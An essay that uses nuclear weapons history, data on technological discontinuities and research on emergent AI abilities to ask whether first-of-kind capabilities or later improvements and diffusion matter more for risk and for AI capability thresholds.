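# Do first-of-kind capabilities matter more for risk than later improvements?

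## The question and the terms it needs

A new technology can matter because it lets someone do something nobody could do before, or because it makes a familiar thing cheaper, stronger or easier. People who study weapons have long asked which of the two changes the world more, and artificial intelligence has made the question practical.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of the puzzle. In July 1945, the United States tested the first atomic bomb, which gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. In November 1952, it tested the first hydrogen bomb, which also fuses light ones. In *Implications of Nuclear Weapons in Total War*, the strategist Bernard Brodie (1957) put the energy of the 1952 explosion at more than five million tons of TNT, compared with 20,000 tons for a standard atomic bomb.

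People who lived through the arrival of both the atomic and the hydrogen bomb disagreed about which was the real break. In a 1946 essay, Brodie concluded that armed forces, which had until then existed to win wars, would now exist chiefly to avert them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* credits the essay, which appeared six years before the first hydrogen bomb, with the first cogent statement of nuclear deterrence. Winston Churchill placed the break later. In a March 1955 speech, printed in Hansard (1955), the record of the British Parliament, he described "an immense gulf between the atomic and the hydrogen bomb" and said that the atomic bomb had left events within human control. Recent writers still differ in which bomb they emphasize. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the development of the atomic bomb*, takes the atomic bomb as a model case of a technology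 that changes the shape of human affairs, while the American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* (2026) says the hydrogen bomb fundamentally changed world politics.

Companies that build the most capable AI systems face this question when they decide in advance which new abilities should require them to add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, has one level for abilities that significantly increase existing dangers and a stricter one for abilities that create a new kind of danger. That ordering makes sense if first-of-kind abilities change risk the most, but if cheaper and more reliable versions of old abilities change it more, the strictest safeguards may be attached to the wrong abilities.

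### Two claims

People who say that firsts matter most are often making two claims. The historical claim is that strategic change clusters at qualitative firsts, meaning that the arrival of a new kind of ability changes what states and other actors can do more than later improvements do. The practical claim is that AI tests and rules should therefore prioritize firsts over improvements. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier makes a version of the practical claim in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, where he argues that regulators should concentrate on new threats and leave intensified versions of old problems largely to existing law.

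The conclusion does not follow from the historical claim alone. Even if nothing after 1945 changed strategy as much as the first atomic bomb did, an inspector who started work in 1946 and looked only for new kinds of weapon would have missed much of the danger, because much of it now came from more governments acquiring a weapon that already existed. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

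The people who designed nuclear controls focused on materials and the spread of weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss the American proposals of 1946 to put the bomb's raw materials under an international organisation. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. The agreement that later succeeded, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, limits the spread of the weapon to more states. So the historical claim could be true of nuclear weapons and the practical claim false, because controls built around material and spread would protect people better than controls built around novelty.

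Even if improvements cause most of the harm in some field, a regulator might still do well to watch for the first appearance of the ability, because that leaves the most time to prepare for the improvements. How much an event matters is a separate question from how useful it is to watch for it. Evidence on one settles the other only with a further argument about what a watcher could do in time.

### Firsts, improvements and spread

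A first-of-kind capability is an ability to bring about an outcome that nobody could bring about before by any available means. A program that translates a contract in one second does not qualify, however useful it is, because a human translator could already produce the same translation. Whether a capability qualifies also depends on how the outcome is described. Brodie recalls that the air raids on Hamburg in July 1943 destroyed about half of the city's housing. The atomic bomb was therefore a first if the outcome is described as "a city ruined by one aircraft carrying one bomb", but not if it is described as "a ruined city".

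A later improvement makes an existing ability more powerful, more reliable, faster, cheaper or easier to use. Diffusion is the spread of an existing ability to more actors. The two often occur together, since more people can buy a cheaper tool, but either can occur without the other. For example, a state can double the range of a missile that nobody else has, and a thief can copy a design without improving it.

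Writers on AI do not always distinguish new capabilities from cheaper or more widespread ones. Frazier's most urgent example of a capability leap is biological weapons moving from the exclusive reach of advanced state programmes into the hands of people with little training. That would be a grave development, but most of it is diffusion in the terms used here. OpenAI's test for a "net new" danger is similarly loose. An outcome can pass if nobody could previously achieve it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost", so a large enough drop in price counts as new. Price is a reasonable concern, but if cheapness and spread count as novelty, then novelty will explain nearly everything, and firsts can no longer be meaningfully compared with improvements.

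### Strategic change and risk

Strategic change means a lasting change in what states or other actors can achieve, deter or must defend against. Risk is something else. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define it as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. Since several actors may hold the same ability, the total has to run over all of them:

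risk = the sum, over every actor with the ability, of (likelihood that the actor causes the harm × severity of that harm)

Suppose one government has a weapon that would kill a million people if used, and the chance that it uses the weapon in a given year is 1 in 1,000. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. If engineers make the weapon twice as deadly, the toll rises to 2,000. If instead nine more governments acquire the original weapon, each as likely to use it as the first, the toll rises to 10,000. A first-of-kind capability held by one cautious owner may therefore add far less risk than a routine improvement that puts the capability within reach of reckless people.

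How much an ability adds depends on what its holder already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, gives the example of an AI model that explains uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material. The explanation might bring a well-equipped laboratory closer to a bomb, but it would hardly help a person who lacks both the centrifuges and the material.

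The likelihoods also depend on one another. Churchill argued in the 1955 speech that once both sides could do each other crippling damage with hydrogen bombs, war might become less likely, because each would know it meant mutual annihilation. If that is right, the hydrogen bomb changed strategy enormously, but it made war more severe and less likely, so we can't infer its net effect on risk from the size of the strategic change. Even if a step changed everything, the claim that it was the most dangerous step needs a separate argument.

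### The AI terms

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that can do a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. Koessler and colleagues take this definition from the British government. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing, once newer models surpass it.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one that measured how well the company's Astra model could turn software flaws into working attacks. Astra had scored 100% on an existing test, but OpenAI feared that the answers had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. Experts separately tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating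 system, where it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that let the attacker run commands on a computer once a file was opened in the browser.

Results like these are hard to interpret without a capability threshold, which is a level of AI ability, set in advance, at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to cross the company's highest threshold for hacking, and held back parts of the model's development and release while strengthening protections.

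Safety engineers in older industries often work with risk directly. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model nearly that precisely, so Koessler and colleagues advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and to use risk estimates to help set them. Capability thresholds then serve as a proxy for risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), which calls such thresholds tripwires, asks that each one be tied to a plausible account of how the capability would create risks beyond those society already faces. A threshold based on novelty is a good proxy only where new capabilities also bring greater risk.

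An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because the developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. After release, the developer cannot recall the copies or control how people use them. According to some of the work Hatz reviews, nuclear weapons have no direct parallel to this. A government that learns how a bomb works still has to obtain uranium or plutonium, but a person who downloads a model can use its capabilities if they have a powerful enough computer. Those capabilities can therefore spread in an afternoon, rather than the years it took for the bomb.

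### What a few famous cases can show

Much of the argument about first-of-kind capabilities rests on a few historical cases. Policy researchers commonly compare cases, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends doing so for AI. It draws on the history of the oil and tobacco industries but denies that AI must follow the same path. How strongly a case supports a conclusion depends on the question it is used to answer.

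Cases are good at showing mechanisms, the steps by which one thing led to another. Ord's study of the atomic bomb traces how Soviet spies got through the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme. This one case shows that theft can shrink the lead gained from a first-of-kind capability, and gives people reason to check whether the same could happen to an AI company.

A single case can also disprove a general rule. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, argues that how far a case's findings generalise depends on which case is chosen. He gives the example of British sociologists who doubted that well-paid workers were losing their class identity. They studied Luton, a prosperous industrial town where the theory was most likely to hold, and found that working-class culture survived there. If the theory failed in Luton, it would probably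 fail in places less favourable to it.

The atomic bomb is the case most likely to support the historical claim that first-of-kind capabilities mattered more than later improvements. Brodie wrote of an "almost universal consensus", formed at once, that the weapon was different and epochal, and few inventions have had such a reception. If a later improvement mattered about as much as the first bomb, the claim is doubtful for ordinary firsts. If the first bomb mattered much more, we can conclude much less about ordinary firsts, because the case was likely to favour the claim anyway.

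Gunpowder looks like a counterexample. By Brodie's account, the people who first saw it used in war, early in the fourteenth century, did not bother to record the occasion. Siege guns first played a major part in a battle about a century later, at Orléans, and even there they were not decisive. Modern firearms came only with breech loading and rifling in the middle of the nineteenth century. A defender of the historical claim can fairly reply that gunpowder was never a first of its kind on the battlefield, because guns displaced arrows and battering rams by doing the same jobs better. Brodie's account supports this reply. But if people decide which inventions were firsts after seeing which ones mattered, the claim cannot be proved wrong, so they have to judge an invention's novelty by what was possible just before it appeared.

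The famous cases cannot give a reliable frequency. The research group AI Impacts has come closest to a count by looking for discontinuities, which are jumps in a measured trend, sized by how many years of earlier progress they equal. Across 37 trends, Grace (2020) reported ten events that each equalled more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. This count is not a general rate, because the search began from about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt, as AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* therefore offers the result only as a loose upper bound for similar trends. A jump in a trend also need not be a first-of-kind capability, since an improvement to an existing one can produce a jump.

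Attempts to correct for the selection involve judgement calls. In the discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, one contributor compares a base rate of 32% with a figure of 42% from another set of cases, then argues that the true rate is substantially lower than 42%. The cases in that second set were whole categories, some as broad as robotics, and a broad category will probably contain at least one jump even if jumps are rare.

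The fame of some advances makes the problem worse for the historical claim. AI Impacts' *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* selects advances associated with important new capabilities or clear turning points, including flight, penicillin and the transistor. That is a sensible way to study important advances, but it cannot show that new capabilities tend to be important, because it leaves out the unimportant ones. Slow improvements seldom have a date or an inventor, and historians have less reason to write them up as cases.

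There is also only one history to study. Hatz notes that writers on the nuclear precedent acknowledge that they cannot compare the nuclear age with one in which the atomic bomb was developed but the hydrogen bomb was not.

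## When an advance is new in kind and when it is more of the same

People use "first" for three events: the first time anyone demonstrates an ability, the first time a new class of actor has it, and the first time it is available at some price or scale. Spaceflight has had all three. The Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in October 1957. In September 2008, SpaceX became the first company to reach orbit with a privately developed liquid-fuelled rocket. From 2019, reusable boosters let SpaceX launch satellites by the thousand and sell fast internet from low orbit to ships and remote farms.

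Sputnik was a first-of-kind capability on any reasonable description. The 2008 launch was diffusion if the outcome is "an object in orbit", since governments had been doing that for half a century, but it was a first if the outcome is "a company in orbit on its own rocket". Cheap launches are harder to classify. They improved an old ability, but they also made it possible to sell fast internet from thousands of low satellites, which nobody had done before. A superpower could perhaps have built such a network in the 1990s, at a price nobody would have paid. Whether the network was "available" then depends on how seriously one takes that possibility.

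So two people can agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether firsts or improvements mattered more. They would disagree less if both described the outcome without mentioning who achieves it or what it costs, and then asked whether anyone could have achieved it before. Under this rule, a capability reaching a new class of actor always counts as diffusion, and a lower price counts as an improvement unless it makes possible something that nobody could have bought before. (OpenAI's "net new" test draws the line elsewhere.) The new actor and the lower price may be just as dangerous, but they no longer count as evidence that firsts matter most.

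Even the date of a first demonstration can be debatable. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which worked for about a month in 1858. It took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The next working cable came in 1866. A historian could reasonably date transatlantic telegraphy to either year, and the choice makes an eight-year difference to how long the world had to adjust.

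### Measuring a jump

Because AI Impacts sizes a jump in years of earlier progress, it can measure how abrupt an advance was without first deciding whether it was new in kind:

size of the jump in years = (new value − previous value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the previous value

In AI Impacts' example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention then takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a jump of 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a century without progress followed by a sudden catch-up to the old trend does not count as a jump.

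How far an advance is ahead of the old trend depends on the shape researchers assume for that trend. The *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. If ships had been growing along a straight line or an exponential curve, it was about 400 years early. But the sizes of British warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in, fit a steeper curve better, and on that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. The answer also depends on what researchers measure. Nuclear weapons were far ahead of the trend in explosive energy per kilogram, but not clearly ahead in cost.

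The full survey covers 38 trends in about 21 areas (Grace's post also gives the number as 37). AI Impacts found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of them, and at least one of a century or more in 15. In 12 trends (32%), a jump of a century or more also clearly broke a well-established pattern. The sample is biased towards jumps, because the researchers asked on Facebook and Quora for examples of abrupt changes, offered a bounty, and searched online for images of graphs with abrupt rises, then kept the cases they could find data for.

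Even in this sample, the large and clear jumps accounted for only about 14% of the total progress in an average trend. This is weak evidence against the historical claim, because progress on a measure is different from strategic change. The Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile. This was a huge jump, but the gun was a poor weapon that could not hit anything smaller than a city. Penicillin produced no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, partly because doctors already had a drug that worked, although it was horrible to take.

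Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with changes in the speed of progress. Fifteen trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, it's a good reason to watch for abrupt advances even if later improvements account for most of the risk, since a jump would often be a sign that faster improvement is coming.

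### How steady progress produces a sudden ability

In 1919, two British airmen made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could already fly at about 30 miles per hour in 1903, roughly what the record liners averaged in 1909, but it could not stay up for long. Speed and range both grew over the following years, and once range reached the 1,600 miles or so needed for the crossing, all the accumulated gains in speed showed up in the transatlantic record at once. Long-range missiles produced the same kind of jump in 1957, when they cut the time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace points out that someone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump.

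Tasks with many steps can produce the same effect. Suppose that a task has ten steps, that all ten must succeed, and that each succeeds with probability p. The chance of completing the task is p multiplied by itself ten times, or p to the power 10:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

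When the success rate at each step rises from 0.8 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, success at the whole task rises more than fivefold. Someone who looked only at finished tasks would think a new ability had appeared, even though tests of each step would show gradual improvement. The first success at a task therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a jump in underlying skill.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to calculate how long a task a model can complete half the time. The length in steps is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p), where ln is the natural logarithm and p is the chance of getting each step right. That gives about 7 steps when p is 0.9, 69 when it is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999. Gains that look tiny on a single-step test can therefore multiply the length of task a model can finish.

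All these figures assume that a single failure ruins the task and that the chance of success at each step does not depend on earlier mistakes. In practice, one mistake can make others more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total as words came up. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later, although models that reason before answering were largely unaffected. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) similarly reports that AI agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each repair began from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. If the chance of success falls this way during a task, models will gain the ability later than the table suggests.

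Dependence between steps can also make a model more likely to complete a task. Suppose half of all ten-step tasks are so easy that every step succeeds, and in the other half each step succeeds with probability 0.8. The average success rate per step is 0.9. The model completes 55% of the tasks, compared with 35% if every step had an independent 0.9 chance of success. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports an analysis by Gus Hamilton which found that the longer an AI agent has kept going without failing, the less likely it is to fail next. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain this pattern.

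Retries make a bigger difference. If someone can notice a failed step and try it once more, their chance of completing that step rises from 80% to 96%, and their chance of completing all ten rises from 11% to 66%. If they can only restart the whole task, twenty attempts still give a 90% chance of at least one success. But this works only if failure is visible and does little to hinder another attempt. A burglar who sets off the alarm at step three, for example, can't keep trying.

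### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have argued about sudden abilities since 2022, when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. In one example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, but Google's PaLM did better at 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

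In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the scoring had created most of the jumps. As in the ten-step calculation, if a model gets credit for a sum only when every digit is right, steady improvement on each digit looks like a sudden gain in arithmetic. When they instead counted the wrong digits in GPT-3's answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they added more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

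Later researchers found that this explains many cases but not all. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear only once a model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls below a threshold, and that the threshold remains under smoother scoring. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. Models improved suddenly on some of the others, but on the rest their results were noisy or got worse. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that sharp changes also occur on continuous measures and in models' internal workings during training.

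These results are compatible with a smooth underlying trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models which predict text equally well have the same abilities, even when those abilities are hard to know in advance. A developer can therefore forecast how well the next model will predict text without knowing what it will be able to do.

Smoother scoring can also give false comfort about harm. A bank transfer fails if even one digit of the account number is wrong. If a harm similarly depends on getting everything right, the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one, and the smoother score is useful mainly as advance warning.

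### Will AI capabilities jump?

Researchers at Google DeepMind accept that thresholds exist but do not expect large jumps in general capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) assumes that general capability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. It does not assume that capability rises smoothly over calendar time, since those inputs could themselves grow very quickly. The researchers' safety plans can cope with surprises as long as they are not too large, frequent or general.

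Their main argument is that when thousands of researchers work on a problem, they split it into many smaller ones, so after a breakthrough on one, overall progress is still limited by the others. They also cite the AI Impacts survey and studies in which broad test scores were fairly predictable. In one, researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Shah and colleagues searched for cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step of scaling, and found only a few. The two they describe each involved a roughly tenfold increase in training computation.

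This is good evidence about general capability. Their case that crossing thresholds will have little effect is weaker. They reason that thresholds are common in other fields but large jumps are rare. However, thresholds produced some of the largest jumps in Grace's survey, including the transatlantic flight and the long-range missile. Bottlenecks can also make an ability arrive more suddenly. Suppose a model does each of nine steps of a task with 99% reliability and the tenth with 5%, so it completes the task less than 5% of the time. If a narrow improvement raises the tenth step to 95%, the model completes the task 87% of the time, even though its general capability has hardly changed.

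Evidence from 2026 doesn't refute the assumption of smooth progress, but it shows that the assumption allows progress to speed up sharply. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The analysis links the faster growth to rising spending on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Because more spending is a larger input, this growth is compatible with Shah and colleagues' assumption, but it still leaves less time to build defences.

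Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that anyone can say how large these advances are. One widely used index, which combines many test scores, has risen in roughly a straight line while time horizons have grown exponentially, and Lewis argues that the two are essentially the same graph with different vertical scales. If time horizons were the true scale, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a reason for such differences. When the steps in a task are independent, the time horizon is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate, so raising reliability from 90% to 99% adds only nine percentage points but makes the horizon about ten times longer. A regulator therefore can't infer from a steady line on a general index whether a particular attack is about to go from nearly always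 failing to usually working.

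## The atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms. Each split frees neutrons that can split other nuclei, and once enough of the metal is close together, an amount called the critical mass, the reaction grows rapidly. Designers have to keep the bomb's parts below the critical mass until it is fired, which limits its size. In a hydrogen bomb, the heat and pressure of an atomic bomb's explosion make light hydrogen nuclei fuse, which releases more energy. Hydrogen has no critical mass, so a designer can keep adding it. The General Advisory Committee (1949), the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, saw no limit to the power of such a bomb except the difficulty of delivering it.

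### The jump of 1945

In 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. By 1945, the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, as Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. That figure assumes explosives had been improving exponentially since gunpowder. Fitting a straight line to the earlier trend, or an exponential curve that leaves out gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years.

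The jump was so large because chemical and nuclear reactions release energy on very different scales, with nothing in between. Grace doubts that the chain reaction explains much, since older explosives also relied on chain reactions. Even if bombs had grown steadily stronger from the discovery of fission in 1938 until 1945, each year would have equaled roughly 1,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

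The atomic bomb is probably the best evidence anyone will find for the historical claim, but later progress was also large by the same measure. On Grace's figures, the best explosive in 1960 was 5 million times as powerful as TNT, and about 1,100 times as powerful as the best in 1945. An exponential trend takes the same time to grow by the same multiple, so the gain over those fifteen years was equivalent to roughly another 6,000 years of progress at the old rate. Fusion made most of that gain possible, so whether it counts as a later improvement depends on whether one classifies the hydrogen bomb as a better atomic bomb or as a new kind of weapon.

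The first atomic bombs did little to lower the cost of explosive power. Around 1920, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 2014 dollars. AI Impacts estimates that Nagasaki-type bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to manufacture, or $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. The evidence is thin. The manufacturing cost is based on what the pilot told an admiral before the Nagasaki flight, that the bomb had cost about $25 million, and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. A 2013 American plan for 3,000 new or refurbished weapons works out at about $400 per ton of TNT equivalent. If these figures are even roughly right, the large fall in cost came from later improvements.

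Generals care more about what a bomb does to its target than about its price per ton of explosive, so the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, compared atomic bombing with firebombing by cost per death. He used an estimate that firebombing cost about $10,000 for each person killed. At that price, killing 100,000 people, his rough figure for one atomic bomb, would have cost $1 billion. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the money of the time, so two atomic bombs roughly matched firebombing even with development costs included. By 1950, when the United States had well over 100 bombs, Christiano estimates that atomic bombing cost about a tenth as much as firebombing. By his reckoning, the bomb took four years to develop and another four to become much better than firebombing.

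### Hiroshima and Tokyo

On the night of 9 March 1945, more than 330 American B-29 bombers burned nearly 16 square miles of Tokyo. On 6 August, a single B-29 dropped an atomic bomb that burned out 4.4 square miles of Hiroshima. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's report *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* counted 70,000 to 80,000 dead or missing in Hiroshima and judged that the Tokyo raid had killed no more people than that. The survey's summary report (1946) estimated that nine months of air attack killed about 330,000 Japanese civilians. By the survey's figures, the two atomic bombs caused about a third of those deaths.

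If the outcome that matters is a ruined city with tens of thousands dead, the atomic bomb was a more efficient way to do what air forces were already doing. In *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima*, the nuclear historian Wellerstein (2014) thinks this understates the difference. The raid on Tokyo, a far larger city, killed at most 7% of the people who lived in the targeted districts, while the atomic bomb killed between 26% and 46% of the people of Hiroshima, depending on the estimate.

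Wellerstein then estimated what the Hiroshima bomb would have done to Tokyo. He applied the death rates recorded at each distance in Hiroshima to a map of Tokyo's population density. Aimed at the district where the firebombing was centred, the bomb would have killed between 213,000 and 344,000 people, although it would have destroyed only a third as much of the city as the firebombing did. Moving the aiming point one kilometre raises the range to between 267,000 and 381,000. These figures are probably too high because the map dates from 1940, when by Wellerstein's account Tokyo had about 7 million people, and only about 5 million were there in 1945.

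Surprise also raised the toll. In Hiroshima, the all-clear had sounded 45 minutes before the explosion, and people had learned to ignore small groups of aircraft. Nagasaki had tunnel shelters for about 30% of its population, and people well inside them escaped injury, but only about 400 people were in the shelters when the bomb fell. Some lives could have been saved if people had known about the weapon. Surprise also contributed to the effect of the Tokyo raid, which was the first massed low-altitude night incendiary attack by B-29s. Later fire raids killed far fewer people. An improvement in tactics can therefore catch people unprepared, just as a new weapon can.

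The atomic bomb's lasting effect was that a defender who let a single aircraft through might lose a city. Before August 1945, an air-raid warden could safely ignore a lone bomber, because it was probably checking the weather.

### Four years of monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. If first-of-kind capabilities bring great power to whoever gets them, the United States should have had such power during those four years. The Department of Energy (1993) published official figures for the stockpile, and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher ones.

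| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, Gartner's count | Official total power, megatons of TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |

For the first half of its monopoly, the United States had few atomic bombs. If each of the 13 it had in 1947 had done as much damage as the one at Hiroshima, together they would have burned about 57 square miles, less than four raids like the one on Tokyo. Burning a city centre also did not necessarily stop the city's factories. The plants that made nearly three-quarters of Hiroshima's industrial output stood on the outskirts, and the American survey judged that they could have been working normally again within 30 days.

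Several commenters on Christiano's post argue that the bombs would have been hard to deliver, because propeller-driven bombers such as the B-29 were slow and increasingly vulnerable to jet fighters. They also argue that the Soviet Union had hidden much of its nuclear programme and that its army could have answered an attack by invading Western Europe. Others think the United States could have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb and chose not to. Christiano guesses that a four-year lead was enough for what AI researchers call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets its holder dominate every rival, and that two years would have been too short.

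The stockpile figures cast doubt on even a four-year advantage, because the arsenal became large only as the monopoly was ending. Its total explosive power rose sixteenfold between 1947 and 1949, almost entirely because the United States built more bombs. The average bomb became only about a quarter more powerful. American leaders also didn't know how long the monopoly would last, which made it hard to exploit. According to one reply to Christiano, some planners expected the Soviet Union to need ten or twenty years.

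The political record of the American nuclear monopoly is mixed. Communists took power in Prague in 1948, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin the same year, and Mao's army captured Peking in early 1949. Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* lists all three as background to the American decision to build the hydrogen bomb. The monopoly prevented none of them, nor did it prevent the Soviet bomb. Churchill believed it had achieved something much larger. In his 1955 speech, recorded in Hansard, he reported a widespread belief that without American nuclear superiority the Iron Curtain would have reached the Atlantic. That may be right, but it depends on whether Stalin would otherwise have attacked, which the events of those years don't show.

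By 1952, the United States had 841 bombs with a total explosive power of about 50 megatons, roughly 1,250 times that of the 1945 stockpile. This growth came entirely from mass production and better fission designs, as the country did not yet have a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry.

### Why the hydrogen bomb might be the real break

The energy of an explosion spreads through a volume, and volume grows with the cube of the radius. The radius of blast damage therefore grows with the cube root of the yield, which is the energy a bomb releases, and the damaged area grows with the square of that radius:

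damage radius ∝ yield^(1/3)

damage area ∝ yield^(2/3)

The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. A 15-megaton bomb has 1,000 times the yield, 10 times the damage radius and 100 times the damage area. Based on the 4.4 square miles damaged at Hiroshima, it would damage about 440 square miles.

A hundred atomic bombs, well spread out, could damage as much land as one hydrogen bomb with a thousand times the energy of each, so the hydrogen bomb damages less land for its energy. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee could not tell whether hydrogen bombs would be cheaper or more expensive than atomic bombs for each square mile destroyed.

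Hydrogen bombs can do great damage even if few of them get through. Suppose that twenty bombers attack and the defenders shoot down eighteen. Two Hiroshima-sized bombs would destroy about 9 square miles, while two 15-megaton bombs would destroy about 880. A defence that stops 90% of attackers would therefore succeed against atomic bombs but fail disastrously against hydrogen bombs. A larger bomb can also land further from its target and still destroy it. In a 1956 American test, a megaton-range bomb dropped from an aircraft landed about four miles from its target. The burnt area of Hiroshima had a radius of little more than a mile, so an atomic bomb that missed by four miles would have spared its target, while a 15-megaton bomb would still have destroyed it.

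### The committee's advice and Churchill's reply

The Soviet test of 1949 led the Atomic Energy Commission to consider an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". Its advisers met in October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. All eight advisers present opposed the effort, although they thought an imaginative programme had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

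Six of them, including Oppenheimer, signed a majority annex. They wrote that the Super was "in a totally different category from an atomic bomb", that it might become a weapon of genocide, and that nobody should ever build one. In a minority annex, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They expected that a test by a country that broke the pledge would be detectable even without inspectors.

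Both groups also argued that the United States did not need the hydrogen bomb to deter others from using it. If the Soviet Union attacked with hydrogen bombs, the majority wrote, a reply with the existing atomic bombs would be "comparably effective". The cube-root rule makes this plausible. The committee expected a hydrogen bomb to damage 20 to 100 times as much land as an atomic bomb, so the 170 atomic bombs of 1949 could have damaged as much land as two to eight hydrogen bombs. The committee therefore thought the hydrogen bomb posed a new danger to humanity but added little to what a country with a large stockpile could threaten.

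The committee's advice comes close to the practical claim that rules should concentrate on first-of-kind capabilities. The same report that opposed the Super called for more work on battlefield atomic weapons, supported a project to make fission bombs more powerful, and complained that the country might be making too little fissile material. A hydrogen bomb test would at least have been a visible threshold, which is an advantage for a treaty. But a pledge only not to cross that threshold would not have limited the stockpile's growth from 170 bombs to 841 in three years.

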